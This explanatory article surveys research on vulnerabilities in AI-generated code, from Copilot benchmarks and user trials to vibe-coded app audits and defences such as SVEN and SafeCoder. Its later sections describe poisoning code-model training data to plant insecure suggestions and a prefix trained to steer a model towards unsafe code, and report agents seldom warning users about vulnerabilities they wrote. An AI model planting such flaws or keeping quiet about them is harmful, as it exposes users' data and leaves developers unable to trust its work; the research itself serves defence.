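# Insecure code from AI coding assistants: vulnerabilities and invented packages

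## How often do coding assistants write vulnerable code?

A coding assistant is an AI tool that writes or completes code in a programmer's editor or in a chat window. GitHub, a large host of open-source code, released Copilot, an early and very popular assistant, in June 2021. It worked like autocomplete. The programmer typed a comment or the name of a function, and Copilot proposed the next lines. Newer assistants take a request in plain English and return a whole program. Coding agents also edit files, run commands and install software by themselves until they finish the task.

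Most code from AI coding assistants runs, but some of it contains vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use to make the program do something it should not. Assistants also sometimes recommend ready-made packages that do not exist, which gives attackers another way to attack. Researchers have been counting the vulnerabilities since 2021, and their estimates of how much of the code is vulnerable range from about a quarter to well over half. A lot of that variation comes from differences in how they counted.

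### One flaw and its fix

Take a website that lets people unsubscribe from its mailing lists. The visitor types an email address, and the server has to delete the matching rows from a database. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and the quickest way to write the command in Python is to paste the address into the middle of it:

```python
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
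```

With an ordinary address this does its job. But suppose a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead. The first quotation mark closes the text early, and the database now has an order to delete every row where the email is blank or where 1 equals 1. One always equals one, so the whole table goes. Programmers call this SQL injection. The fix is no longer than the flaw:

```python
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = %s", (email,))
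```

In this parameterised query, `%s` marks where the address goes, and the program passes the address to the database separately. The database treats whatever the visitor typed as text, never as part of the command. Both versions give the same result for a normal address, so a programmer who only checks that the code works will accept either.

The non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered public list of flaw types in which SQL injection is CWE-89. Static analysis checks code for flaws without running it. A static scanner such as GitHub's CodeQL can trace a visitor's text from a web form into a SQL query and raise an alert.

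### Copilot in 2021

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) published the first systematic count, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, within months of Copilot's release. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each stopping where the obvious next lines could contain a particular flaw, and asked Copilot for up to 25 ways to finish each one. About 40% of the 1,689 usable programs that resulted were vulnerable. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion, which a novice is probably most likely to accept, was vulnerable for 39% of the unfinished programs.

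Most of the scenarios (54) varied the type of flaw. The team took 18 of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's "most dangerous" list for that year and wrote three scenarios for each, in Python or C. Of the 1,084 resulting programs, 44% were vulnerable (50% in C, 38% in Python), but the rate varied widely by weakness. It was 19% for cross-site scripting, where a visitor can plant a script in a page that other people will open, and 60% for path traversal, where a visitor can reach files outside the folder meant for them. In three C scenarios where safe code has to check that the system supplied the memory it asked for, 58 of 66 programs were vulnerable.

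Another 17 scenarios all tested for SQL injection, using an unsubscribe function much like the one above with changes to the wording and surrounding code. Of the 407 resulting programs, 37% were vulnerable. Most changes had little effect, but the neighbouring code mattered. None of 18 programs was vulnerable when the file already contained a safely written database function, compared with 17 of 18 when it contained an unsafe one. The smaller effects are harder to trust. Naming a famous Python programmer as the file's author gave 4 vulnerable programs out of 25, compared with 6 for the unaltered prompt, and Pearce and colleagues warn that samples this small may not support statistical conclusions.

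The remaining 18 scenarios used Verilog, a chip-design language for which Copilot had much less training data. Only 28% of the 198 programs were vulnerable, but this is not evidence that Copilot was safer at chip design.

 It often failed to produce valid Verilog at all (one scenario yielded no usable program), and the team threw out whatever did not compile.

The totals depend on how the team decided what counted as vulnerable. They used CodeQL to check 40 of the 54 Python and C scenarios in the main set. They checked the other 14 and all of the Verilog by hand, because some flaws depend on things a scanner cannot work out, such as which uploaded files would be dangerous for a given site. They checked each program only for the flaw its scenario was meant to test, so a login page with a safe query but a badly stored password could pass. They did not check whether the programs worked, and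 code with unfinished queries or calls to undefined functions also passed. CodeQL may also have flagged some safe code as vulnerable.

So the 40% figure measures how often Copilot writes a well-known flaw when the task makes that flaw easy to write. Everyday code offers fewer such opportunities. A function that sorts a list or formats a date usually isn't exposed to attackers, so the rate per snippet is probably lower in ordinary work. But a finished application may contain hundreds of functions, and one insecure query can be enough to compromise the database.

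### Later models and the CSET test

Majdinasab and colleagues reran the Python scenarios on newer versions of Copilot in 2023 and found that the share of vulnerable code had dropped from about 37% to 27%. Khoury and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write 21 programs in five languages, and only five were secure at the first attempt. Seven more became secure after the researchers specifically prompted it to correct them.

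Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) cite that ChatGPT result in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They also ran their own test in early 2024, giving 67 prompts to GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and three small open models (Code Llama, WizardCoder and Mistral). All the prompts asked for code in C and came from LLMSecEval, a public set written to draw out the weaknesses on MITRE's list.

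Unlike CodeQL, their checker, ESBMC, searches through the possible runs of a program for one that breaks a safety rule, for example by reading past the end of an array, dividing by zero or failing to release memory. If it finds such a run, the program fails the check.

About 48% of the snippets failed and about 30% passed. The rest did not compile, or the checker reached no verdict. Among only the snippets that passed or failed, the failure rate was roughly 62%. Every model produced buggy code on at least 40% of the prompts, and GPT-3.5 did slightly better than GPT-4, although GPT-4 is generally the stronger model.

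Ji and colleagues describe their figure as a rough upper bound on what models produce with minimal intervention, which seems about right for the models of the time. Both the prompts and the use of C made vulnerable code more likely. C programmers must manage memory by hand, and the most common bugs in the test (invalid pointers, buffer overflows and memory leaks) are much rarer in a language like Python. Three of the five models were also far smaller than anything a software company would be likely to deploy.

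Insecure output is one of three classes of risk in the report. Attackers can also target the model itself, for instance by planting bad code in its training data or hiding instructions in a web page it reads. The third class develops more slowly, as flawed AI code ends up in public repositories and developers train the next models on it.

Ji and colleagues object that the job of checking code for security now falls mainly on the user. A large company with a proper review process can catch many of the flaws, but a small business may never check for them. Ji and colleagues want AI developers to remove known vulnerable code from training data and to test models for security as well as function. They also want the makers of coding tools to build in security checks, and US agencies such as NIST, which sets technical standards, to extend their guidance on secure design to these models.

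### From scanners to working exploits

Scanner-based tests can count broken code as safe, because a program that does nothing contains nothing for the scanner to flag. This makes the results of CyberSecEval, a benchmark that Meta released in 2023, harder to interpret. It used scanning rules to compare versions of Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT, and found that the models that were better at coding were more likely to write insecure code. Those models may have been worse at security, or they may have completed more of the risky code that weaker models got wrong.

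Using an AI model to judge the code has its own problems. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, had ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini write three office scripts each. They then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review each script and list up to five flaws. It listed 45 across the nine scripts, the maximum. Kahn and Hastings conclude that the risk does not depend on the model, but because every script reached the cap, the counts would be equal even if some models wrote more flaws than others.

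Another method is to run the program and attack it. A functional test first sends ordinary requests and checks the answers. Then an exploit sends hostile ones, such as the `' OR '1'='1` from the earlier example, and checks whether the rows are gone. If they are, the vulnerability is real. A program that does nothing fails the functional test, so it can't pass as secure. This method only finds the holes that the benchmark's designers thought to attack, so the vulnerability rates it produces are best read as a minimum.

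Tests of this kind produce two rates that people often confuse. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and solves 60, and exploits succeed against 30 of those 60 solutions. Then 50% of its working programs are unsafe, and it has solved 30% of the tasks safely. The other 70 attempts include 40 programs that never worked, so 70% is not the share of its code that is vulnerable. One rate can also change while the other stays the same. If a stronger model solves 90 tasks, 45 of them unsafely, the share of tasks solved safely rises from 30% to 45%, but 50% of its working programs are still unsafe.

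BaxBench, which appeared in 2025, applies the method to web backends, the part of a site that runs on the server. It has 28 scenarios, including a forum, a shopping cart and an unsubscribe service. Models must build each one in 14 frameworks across six languages, for 392 tasks in total. In the original evaluation, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct programs for 62% of the tasks. On average across the models, exploits worked against around half of the correct programs.

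SusVibes, from December 2025, tests coding agents inside real open-source projects. Its 200 tasks are a deliberately hard sample, because each requests a feature that human programmers had originally implemented with a vulnerability. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 61% of the tasks, but only 10.5% had code that was both working and secure. About five in six of its working solutions were therefore insecure. Both o1 and Sonnet 4 are several generations old by late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

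### Veracode's series, 2025 to 2026

For newer models, the longest-running series comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanning and repair tools and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) uses 80 tasks, five for each pairing of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) with four types of flaw. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment, and there is a safe and an unsafe way to do it. The prompts never mention security, and the company's own scanner marks the results. The models work without an agent's tools or a human reviewer. Veracode's pass rate measures something different from both rates above, because it does not depend on whether the program does its job.

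The average pass rate, the share of cases in which models wrote code without security flaws, barely changed in a year. Veracode's first report, in July 2025, found flaws in 45% of cases, a pass rate of 55% (Veracode, 2025). The rate was 55% again in spring 2026. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), published in July, put it at 56% across more than 100 models and four rounds of testing, although by then nearly all the code was free of syntax errors.

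The average covers more than 100 models, many of them old or small, so it doesn't describe the assistant a programmer is likely to use today. The leading models did better, and their scores changed differently over time. In October 2025, Veracode (2025) recorded scores of 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, 70% for GPT-5, and 49% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the top score among 11 ranked models was 68%, for GPT-5.5, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62%. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol had tied at 73%.

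OpenAI's best score has therefore hardly changed in a year, while Anthropic's Opus models have risen 24 points to reach the same level. The top score overall rose by only one point, since Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) gives 72% for the 2025 leader. Veracode's announcement gives the previous high as 68%, which would make the gain five points.

The October update also put the average at 62%, up from 56%, which Veracode called the first meaningful gain since the series began. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, checked the arithmetic and was not convinced. The 62% is the mean of 18 models, a different set from July's 11, so some of the rise may come from the addition of stronger models. The published breakdowns also average less than the headline figure, at about 50% across the four flaw types and 53% across the four languages. The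 spring figures have a similar gap, with a flaw-type average of 49% and a headline of 55%, even though each type has the same number of tasks. Vonk found no explanation of the weighting.

The breakdown by flaw is more informative than the average. These are the pass rates from the three 2026 editions:

| Type of flaw | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
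| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

In log injection, a visitor's text reaches the program's log file unfiltered and can pass for a genuine entry. SQL injection has a standard one-line fix, but to prevent log injection, the model has to work out which values came from a visitor and follow them through the program. Veracode argues that current models do this poorly. Some of the gap could also come from the scanner, which may flag code that nobody could exploit in a finished application. A test with live exploits on the same tasks would help to separate these two explanations.

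The overall average depends heavily on which four types of flaw Veracode picked. The October models averaged about 86% on SQL injection and cryptography, but about 15% on cross-site scripting and log injection.

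## Does software built with assistants end up less secure?

Benchmarks count the flaws in the code a model writes, but programmers decide what to keep. A programmer who knows SQL may notice a query with a visitor's text pasted into it and rewrite it, while one who doesn't may accept it, and may check it less carefully than their own code. Five trials published between 2022 and 2026 tested the overall effect directly by giving some programmers an assistant, withholding it from others and comparing the finished code. One reported less secure code from the people with an assistant, and the other four found no clear overall difference.

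### The Stanford trial

The trial that found harm comes from Stanford. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 33 people an assistant built on codex-davinci-002, a relative of the model behind the first Copilot, and had 14 others work without one. Two-thirds of the 47 were undergraduates, and 15% wrote code professionally. Everyone had up to two hours and could search the web. The team discarded one of the six tasks because its wording was too vague. These are the shares of each group that gave a secure answer to the other five:

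| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a SQL table (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The control group was so small that each person in it accounts for seven percentage points. The C row is also less favourable to the assistant than it looks, because none of the secure answers in the assisted group fully solved the problem.

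Screen recordings helped Perry and colleagues work out how the flaws got in. In the encryption task, one participant received working code for a modern cipher, but the code dropped the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect tampering. The participant assumed the tag was unnecessary and submitted the answer. In the folder task, the assistant's code typically checked whether the path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../secrets.txt` passes that check, but the two dots lead back out of the folder. Participants who got this right tended to know about the problem already or to find it while searching the web. The team suspects that the assisted group searched less.

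The paper's statistics are weaker than its headline finding of "significantly less secure code" suggests. Some raw differences were significant, such as the share of participants who wrote insecure encryption (51% with the assistant, 14% without). But after Perry and colleagues controlled for security training, programming experience and student status, and corrected for running several tests, no single task showed a significant effect. With all five tasks combined, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant. A gap that large would occur about 5.6% of the time even if the assistant made no difference, just above the usual 5% cut-off.

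The paper also reports the SQL result inconsistently. According to its text, 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the control group wrote code open to SQL injection, but its table of results lists 21% for the control group. The difference between the groups is statistically significant only with the 7% figure.

On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group did. Within the assisted group, those who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more. On the folder task, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote secure code.

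Participants who got secure code from the assistant tended to give it function declarations to fill in or have it write small helper functions, and 87% of the secure answers involved significant edits to its output. Many participants used the assistant's last answer as their next prompt, but this was much less common among the prompts that led to secure code. On most tasks, people who changed the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the output is, wrote fewer insecure answers. I would not put much weight on that as advice, because people who adjust settings may simply be more likely to check their code.

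### A longer task in C

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students a more ordinary task, with two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C. The program stored the items as a linked list, in which each item holds the memory address of the next. A careless programmer can easily write code that follows an invalid address or writes past the end of a piece of text. Half of the students got inline suggestions from code-cushman-001, a less powerful model than the one used in the Stanford study. Three of the researchers then read every submission by hand, without knowing which group it came from.

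The assisted students averaged fewer severe bugs per line, 22% fewer in functions that passed the tests, but with so few participants this could be chance. The team's statistical claim is only that the assisted group's rate of severe bugs was at most 10% above the control group's. The team chose 10% as the largest increase it would tolerate, borrowing the threshold from medical trials. Later papers sometimes report this threshold as a measured increase. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), for example, describes the result as 10% more security bugs. The team's claim is also statistically significant at the usual level only for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), and narrowly misses that level for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06).

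Counting bugs per line also favours the assisted group, because it wrote longer programs (281 lines on average, compared with 248 for the control group). The assisted group had 2.21 severe bugs per function that compiled, slightly more than the control group's 2.09.

Sandoval and colleagues traced the origins of 564 bugs in the assisted group's code. The students had introduced 63% by hand, and 36% came from suggestions they accepted, sometimes with edits. The students wrote 60% of the lines, so bugs were about as frequent in their code as in the model's. But each could lead the other to repeat a mistake. In one common bug, the program keeps the address of an item's name instead of copying the name, and may later read memory it has already released. For 17 of the 24 students whose code had this bug, it first appeared in a suggestion. When a student made the mistake first, the model usually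 went on to suggest it too.

The programming language probably explains part of the disagreement with the Stanford study. Perry and colleagues found no clear harm on their one C task either, and nobody copied the assistant's output directly on that task, partly because it kept answering in other languages. The tasks also differed. Most of the Stanford tasks depended on a specific piece of security knowledge, such as which library is safe, and a student who lacked it could easily accept a wrong answer within the two-hour limit. The shopping list task mostly required careful memory handling, and participants had two weeks to complete it. The samples were more alike, since most participants in both studies were students, but with a control group of only 14, chance could have had a large effect on the results.

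A third early trial also used C and found no significant effect. Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, had 25 people, nearly all students, solve one problem with Copilot and another without it. On the easier problem, a sign-in function, the median security score was 82 out of 100 either way. On the harder one, which processed a file of transactions, it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without. Asare and colleagues suggest that Copilot may help when people are struggling, but a difference of that size could easily be chance in such a small sample (p = 0.36).

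### Copilot and the authors of known bugs

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) compared Copilot with human programmers. In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, they had Copilot write code at places in C and C++ projects where a person had introduced a known vulnerability. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code about 33% of the time and the later fix about 25%. It was more likely to repeat older vulnerabilities than recent ones.

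"Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?" concludes that Copilot is not as bad as human developers. However, the researchers chose only cases where humans had introduced vulnerabilities, so the human failure rate was 100% and Copilot could hardly have done worse. A fairer test would also include places where humans wrote safe code, and count how often Copilot adds a flaw there.

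*How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) reports that other comparisons have similar problems and that their results contradict each other. In one large study, the models worked from descriptions of finished human code, so their task differed from the humans' task. Another study gave the models and humans the same 72 tasks, but one person wrote all of the human answers.

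### Trials with newer assistants

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. The researchers hired freelance developers to build part of a website where users register, log in and manage a list of links. Of the 159 developers in the final sample, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, a third used the paid version and a third used no AI. The researchers checked each working program for five kinds of flaw and gave it a point for each one it avoided. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences were not statistically significant, although the difference between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065).

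The gains were concentrated in two of the five flaws:

| Flaw | Share vulnerable without AI | Share vulnerable with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 19% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 11% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 76% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 95% |
| Poor input validation | 83% | 84% |

In cross-site request forgery, another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended. The pattern resembles Veracode's breakdown by type of flaw. Programming experience had a clearer effect than Gemini, with each additional standard deviation of experience associated with 23% higher odds of avoiding each flaw. Previous security experience made no significant difference.

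Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested 44 professional developers on two Java tasks. Each developer did one task with Copilot (running on GPT-4o) and the other without AI. The first task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the second was to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail inbox through Google's login system. On the second task, 20 of the 22 people with Copilot got the program working, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 people and 62 minutes without it.

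No one in either group wrote fully secure code. On the connection task, nobody checked that the server's certificate matched its name, which would let an attacker impersonate the server. Most people also allowed outdated encryption or left the version unspecified (19 of 22 without Copilot and 18 with it). Because everyone failed the overall standard, we can learn little from the trial about whether Copilot affects people's ability to meet it. Comparing individual mistakes is more useful, but that showed no significant effect either.

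The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, yet only two of the 44 deliberately raised it in their prompts. Developers recognised that their code was insecure in only eight answers without Copilot and three with it. The difference is in the same direction as the Stanford finding on confidence, but it is not significant, and the people without AI were overconfident too. Yet in an earlier survey by the security company Snyk, which *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites, 56.4% of software professionals said that insecure AI suggestions were common.

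Even these newer trials tested assistants that are now old. No published trial appears to have compared programmers with and without the coding agents of late 2026. Agents may write safer code than GPT-4o did, but they write much more of it before a person reviews it, so the earlier results may overstate or understate the risk from agents.

### Code in public projects

Field studies examine code that people kept. In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) examined AI-generated snippets in public repositories. According to Andročec's summary in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), they found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones. The weaknesses covered 43 CWE types, eight of them on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous.

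These rates are lower than the 40% that Pearce and colleagues found using tasks chosen to invite flaws. The GitHub snippets came from ordinary projects, so the lower rates don't mean that programmers filtered out vulnerable code. The figures also don't include a rate for human-written code in the same projects, so they show that vulnerable AI code reaches real software, but not that the software would have been safer without assistants.

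### Vibe coding and the open database

In vibe coding, a person describes an app to an AI and accepts the code without reading it. This removes the programmer's judgement, which the trials above were designed to measure. One mistake has exposed many of these apps, and it is easy to miss because the app still works.

Suppose someone asks for a messaging app. The AI builds a web page that runs in the visitor's browser and fetches messages straight from a hosted database. To connect, the page needs a database key. Anything in the page is visible to its visitors, so anyone can open the browser's developer tools and copy the key. This is fine as long as the key only identifies the app, and the database itself decides which rows each visitor may read. Programmers call these rules row-level security. In Supabase, a popular hosted database, a basic version looks like this:

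```sql
ALTER TABLE messages ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY "read own messages" ON messages
  FOR SELECT USING (auth.uid() = user_id);
```

The first command blocks access to the table unless a rule permits it. The second lets logged-in users read the rows that carry their own user ID. If the AI leaves both out, the app still looks right, because the page requests only the current user's messages. But an attacker can take the key and use it to download every message directly from the database.

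Lovable, a service that builds apps from a description, generated many sites whose databases had inadequate row-level security. Attackers could read users' data without logging in. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-48757 in the public catalogue of specific vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*).

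Deng and colleagues also carried out a systematic audit. They searched GitHub for traces of Lovable and Claude Code, and kept projects in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines. Of the resulting 9,041 apps, 984 were live web apps, and they picked 200 of those at random. AI agents audited the code and tried harmless attacks on the live sites. Two of the researchers then reviewed each remaining candidate vulnerability and counted it only if both judged it exploitable.

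They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, with at least one in 182 of the 200 apps (91%). They rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical. The most common type was broken access control, which includes missing row-level rules and affected 64% of the apps. One app, a platform for healthcare providers, exposed a large volume of customer information this way.

The 91% figure is good evidence that vibe-coded apps often go live with serious flaws. It is much weaker evidence that AI made them worse, because the team did not audit a matching set of apps by human programmers. Many small sites built in a hurry might also do badly under four AI audits and a round of live attacks. Deng and colleagues list rates from OWASP, a non-profit that tracks web security, which finds broken access control in under 4% of applications. But they warn against a direct comparison, since OWASP's data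 come from different software and methods.

### Secrets in the code

A database key can safely be public if row-level rules restrict the data it can access, but many other keys can't. For example, anyone who has the key to a paid service such as OpenAI's can run up charges on the owner's account, so that key belongs on a server where visitors can't get it. A hard-coded secret is a private key or password written directly into the source code, where anyone who can read the code can take it.

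Deng and colleagues found a project whose instruction file directed Claude Code to put the app's OpenAI key in the code and "protect" it with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount. The agent complied and added a comment giving the size of the shifts. Another app stored users' login tokens in the browser in base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse without a key.

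Developers also make this mistake without AI. In the Gmail task, Mousavi and colleagues found people in both groups who typed the app's secret into the source code or saved it unencrypted in a local file. When the researchers later had Copilot review the finished code for security, it advised against hard-coding secrets but could not undo the exposure.

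## Why do models write insecure code, and what reduces it?

A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which it learned to do by predicting the next token in a huge amount of existing text and code. Public code contains many SQL queries with a visitor's text pasted into them, so when a model starts a query, pasting in the text is a likely continuation. Nothing in this kind of training marks that version as worse than the parameterised one.

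Later training doesn't fix this on its own. In instruction tuning, developers train a model on example requests with good answers so that it does what people ask. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) measured six small open models before and after ordinary instruction tuning. The share of secure code rose by only 3 to 10 percentage points, to between 59% and 70%. Developers also reward models for writing programs that pass tests, but both queries would pass an ordinary test.

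A model that often writes insecure code may still be able to write a secure version and explain the difference. Much of the work on reducing flaws therefore focuses on getting the model to write the secure version more often.

### Agents copy the code around them

The code already in a project affects that choice. In 2021, Copilot was much more likely to write an unsafe query in a file that already contained one, and coding agents read far more of a project than Copilot did. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents also repeat a project's existing vulnerabilities in the code they write.

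Their controlled test had 96 tasks, covering 24 small web backends in each of four programming frameworks. In each task, the agent added a new backend to a project with either no backends or up to five finished ones. The new backend did not depend on the existing ones, and the prompt did not mention them. The team prepared a secure and an insecure version of every existing backend. They tested the new backend with ordinary requests and live exploits. The agents were Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5 or the Chinese model GLM 5.3) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol). Compared with having no existing backends, insecure ones lowered the share of new backends that were both working and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

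The effect was much larger in real projects. Sun and colleagues removed code from open-source C and C++ projects at the site of a known memory bug and had the agent write the missing part. They built 20 pairs of tasks from five projects. The tasks in each pair differed in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check. The team also tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on these tasks. On average, the success rate was 35 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe. Every model's rate fell by at least 25 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell the most, from 91% to 42%.

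These 20 pairs are not typical tasks, because the team looked for bugs with closely related code elsewhere in the project. An answer counted as a success if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the bug no longer did so, so some "secure" answers may not have worked properly. There was also no neutral version to compare against, so the 35 points combine the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones.

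The agents seem to copy specific patterns rather than become careless in general. Neighbouring programs had little consistent effect when their type of flaw didn't apply to the new program. Telling agents to follow the project's existing style widened the gap in C and C++ to 39 to 55 points. With a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code, or a general reminder about security, the gap was still 11 to 32 points. In the backend test, agents given the warning also benefited less from secure neighbours than agents told to follow the existing style.

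Sun and colleagues then questioned three of the models about the vulnerable C and C++ code they had written. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, the models identified the specific vulnerability in 70% of cases. In a separate copy of each conversation, the team asked why the model had written the code that way, and about 77% of the answers cited similarly vulnerable code elsewhere in the project. This explanation fits the controlled comparison, although a model's account of its own output isn't always reliable. The agents rarely raised the problem on their own; Opus 5.5 warned the user in 12% of the cases where it had written the vulnerability, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

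### Planted training data

If models learn common patterns, an attacker can try to plant an insecure one in the training data, which is called data poisoning. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on code completion models before Copilot existed, in *You Autocomplete Me*. They added a few specially written files to a model's training data, which made the model more likely to suggest an insecure option in contexts they had chosen. They could also target a particular developer or project, making the insecure suggestion much more likely in the victim's files. The existing defences they tried were largely ineffective, and other researchers have since looked for ways to make planted material harder to detect.

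These were laboratory attacks on models such as GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. Current models learn from far more data and go through several later stages of training, so we can't tell from these attacks how much planted code it would take to influence one. An attacker may not need access to the training data, since bad code in a project can steer an agent that reads it. Sun and colleagues note that deliberately planted code would work the same way, although they did not test this.

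### SVEN

He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, used this sensitivity to context as a defence. A model computes a set of numbers for each token in its input and uses them to predict later tokens. Their method, SVEN, puts a short learned sequence of such numbers in front of the prompt, as if the model had already processed some text. They trained one of these prefixes to steer the model towards secure code, and another to steer it towards unsafe code, to test how far an attacker could degrade it. The model does not change, and each prefix is only about 0.1% of its size.

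The training data consisted of 803 pairs of functions, each showing the code before and after a programmer fixed a vulnerability. In one pair, the fix was to pass a visitor's text through a function called `escape`, which makes any script in it harmless. Most of the code in a pair is the same in both versions, so SVEN treats the changed and unchanged parts differently. Training adjusts the prefixes to minimise a loss, a number that measures how far they are from the desired behaviour:

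```
loss = L_LM + w_CT * L_CT + w_KL * L_KL
```

`L_LM`, the language-modelling term, adds −log(p) for each changed token, where p is that token's probability under the matching prefix. It falls as the secure prefix makes the fixed code more likely and the unsafe prefix makes the flawed code more likely.

`L_CT`, the contrastive term, trains the two prefixes to produce different predictions. It adds −log(p / (p + q)), where q is the probability of the same token under the opposite prefix. Suppose the secure prefix gives `escape` a probability of 0.6. If the unsafe prefix also gives it 0.6, the term is −log(0.5), or about 0.69. If the unsafe prefix gives it only 0.2, the term falls to −log(0.75), or about 0.29.

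`L_KL` covers the unchanged tokens. It penalises a prefix that alters ordinary code by measuring how much the model's predictions with the prefix differ from its predictions without it (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The weights `w_CT` and `w_KL` set the balance between the loss terms. He and Vechev found that raising `w_CT` too far made the model write fewer correct programs, while raising `w_KL` too far weakened the prefixes' control over security.

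On the 2.7-billion-parameter version of the open model CodeGen, the secure prefix raised the share of secure programs from 59% to 92%, and the unsafe prefix lowered it to 37%. A plain comment stating that the code was secure had no such effect. With the secure prefix, the model's first-attempt score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with tests, fell from 14.0% to 11.7%. He and Vechev describe this loss of correctness as minor, but it is about a sixth of the model's original score.

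Those security results cover the nine types of flaw in the training data. The gains were smaller on types that SVEN had not been trained on. The share of secure code rose from 53% to 77% on one set of four types, and from 49% to 57% on another set of 13.

### SafeCoder

SafeCoder, which He and colleagues proposed in 2024, builds security into instruction tuning, whereas SVEN adds it to a finished model. The training data includes ordinary requests with good answers, to keep the model good at other tasks, and coding requests that each have a secure and an unsafe answer. For the tokens that differ between the two answers, SafeCoder adds −log(p) to the loss in the secure answer, as SVEN does, and −log(1 − p) in the unsafe one, where p is the probability the model gives the token. The second term grows as the model makes the unsafe token more likely.

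He and colleagues also automated the search for examples. They filtered 145 million code changes on GitHub by keyword and size, then used CodeQL to confirm that a change had removed a vulnerability. This left 465 usable examples, and SVEN's data brought the total to 1,268, covering 25 types of flaw.

With SafeCoder, the six models wrote secure code in 89% to 93% of cases, 21 to 30 percentage points more than with ordinary instruction tuning. Their first-attempt scores on HumanEval were one to three points lower. But the security improvement mostly didn't carry over to types of flaw outside the training data. Of four models tested on these, Mistral-7B gained about 10 points, two hardly changed and one got four points worse.

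Both teams' measures of success were also flawed. They used CodeQL to judge security, discarded programs that did not compile, and tested correctness on a separate set of problems. A model could therefore do well on each measure without writing much code that was both secure and correct.

### Does the hardened code still work?

Methods that make generated code more secure often don't increase the share of programs that are both secure and correct. In a cross-site scripting task reported in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024), SVEN, one such method, raised the share of secure programs from 23% to 100%, but the share that were both secure and correct fell from 18% to 4%.

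*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) re-tested SVEN, SafeCoder and two other methods, checking the same programs for both function and security flaws. On 1,140 Python tasks, three of the four methods, including SVEN and SafeCoder, generally lowered the share of programs that both worked and raised no security alerts. The researchers then read the cases where a method had turned one model's working but insecure program into a secure but broken one. SVEN had simply removed the risky code in 75% of its 69 cases, and SafeCoder in 60% of its 20.

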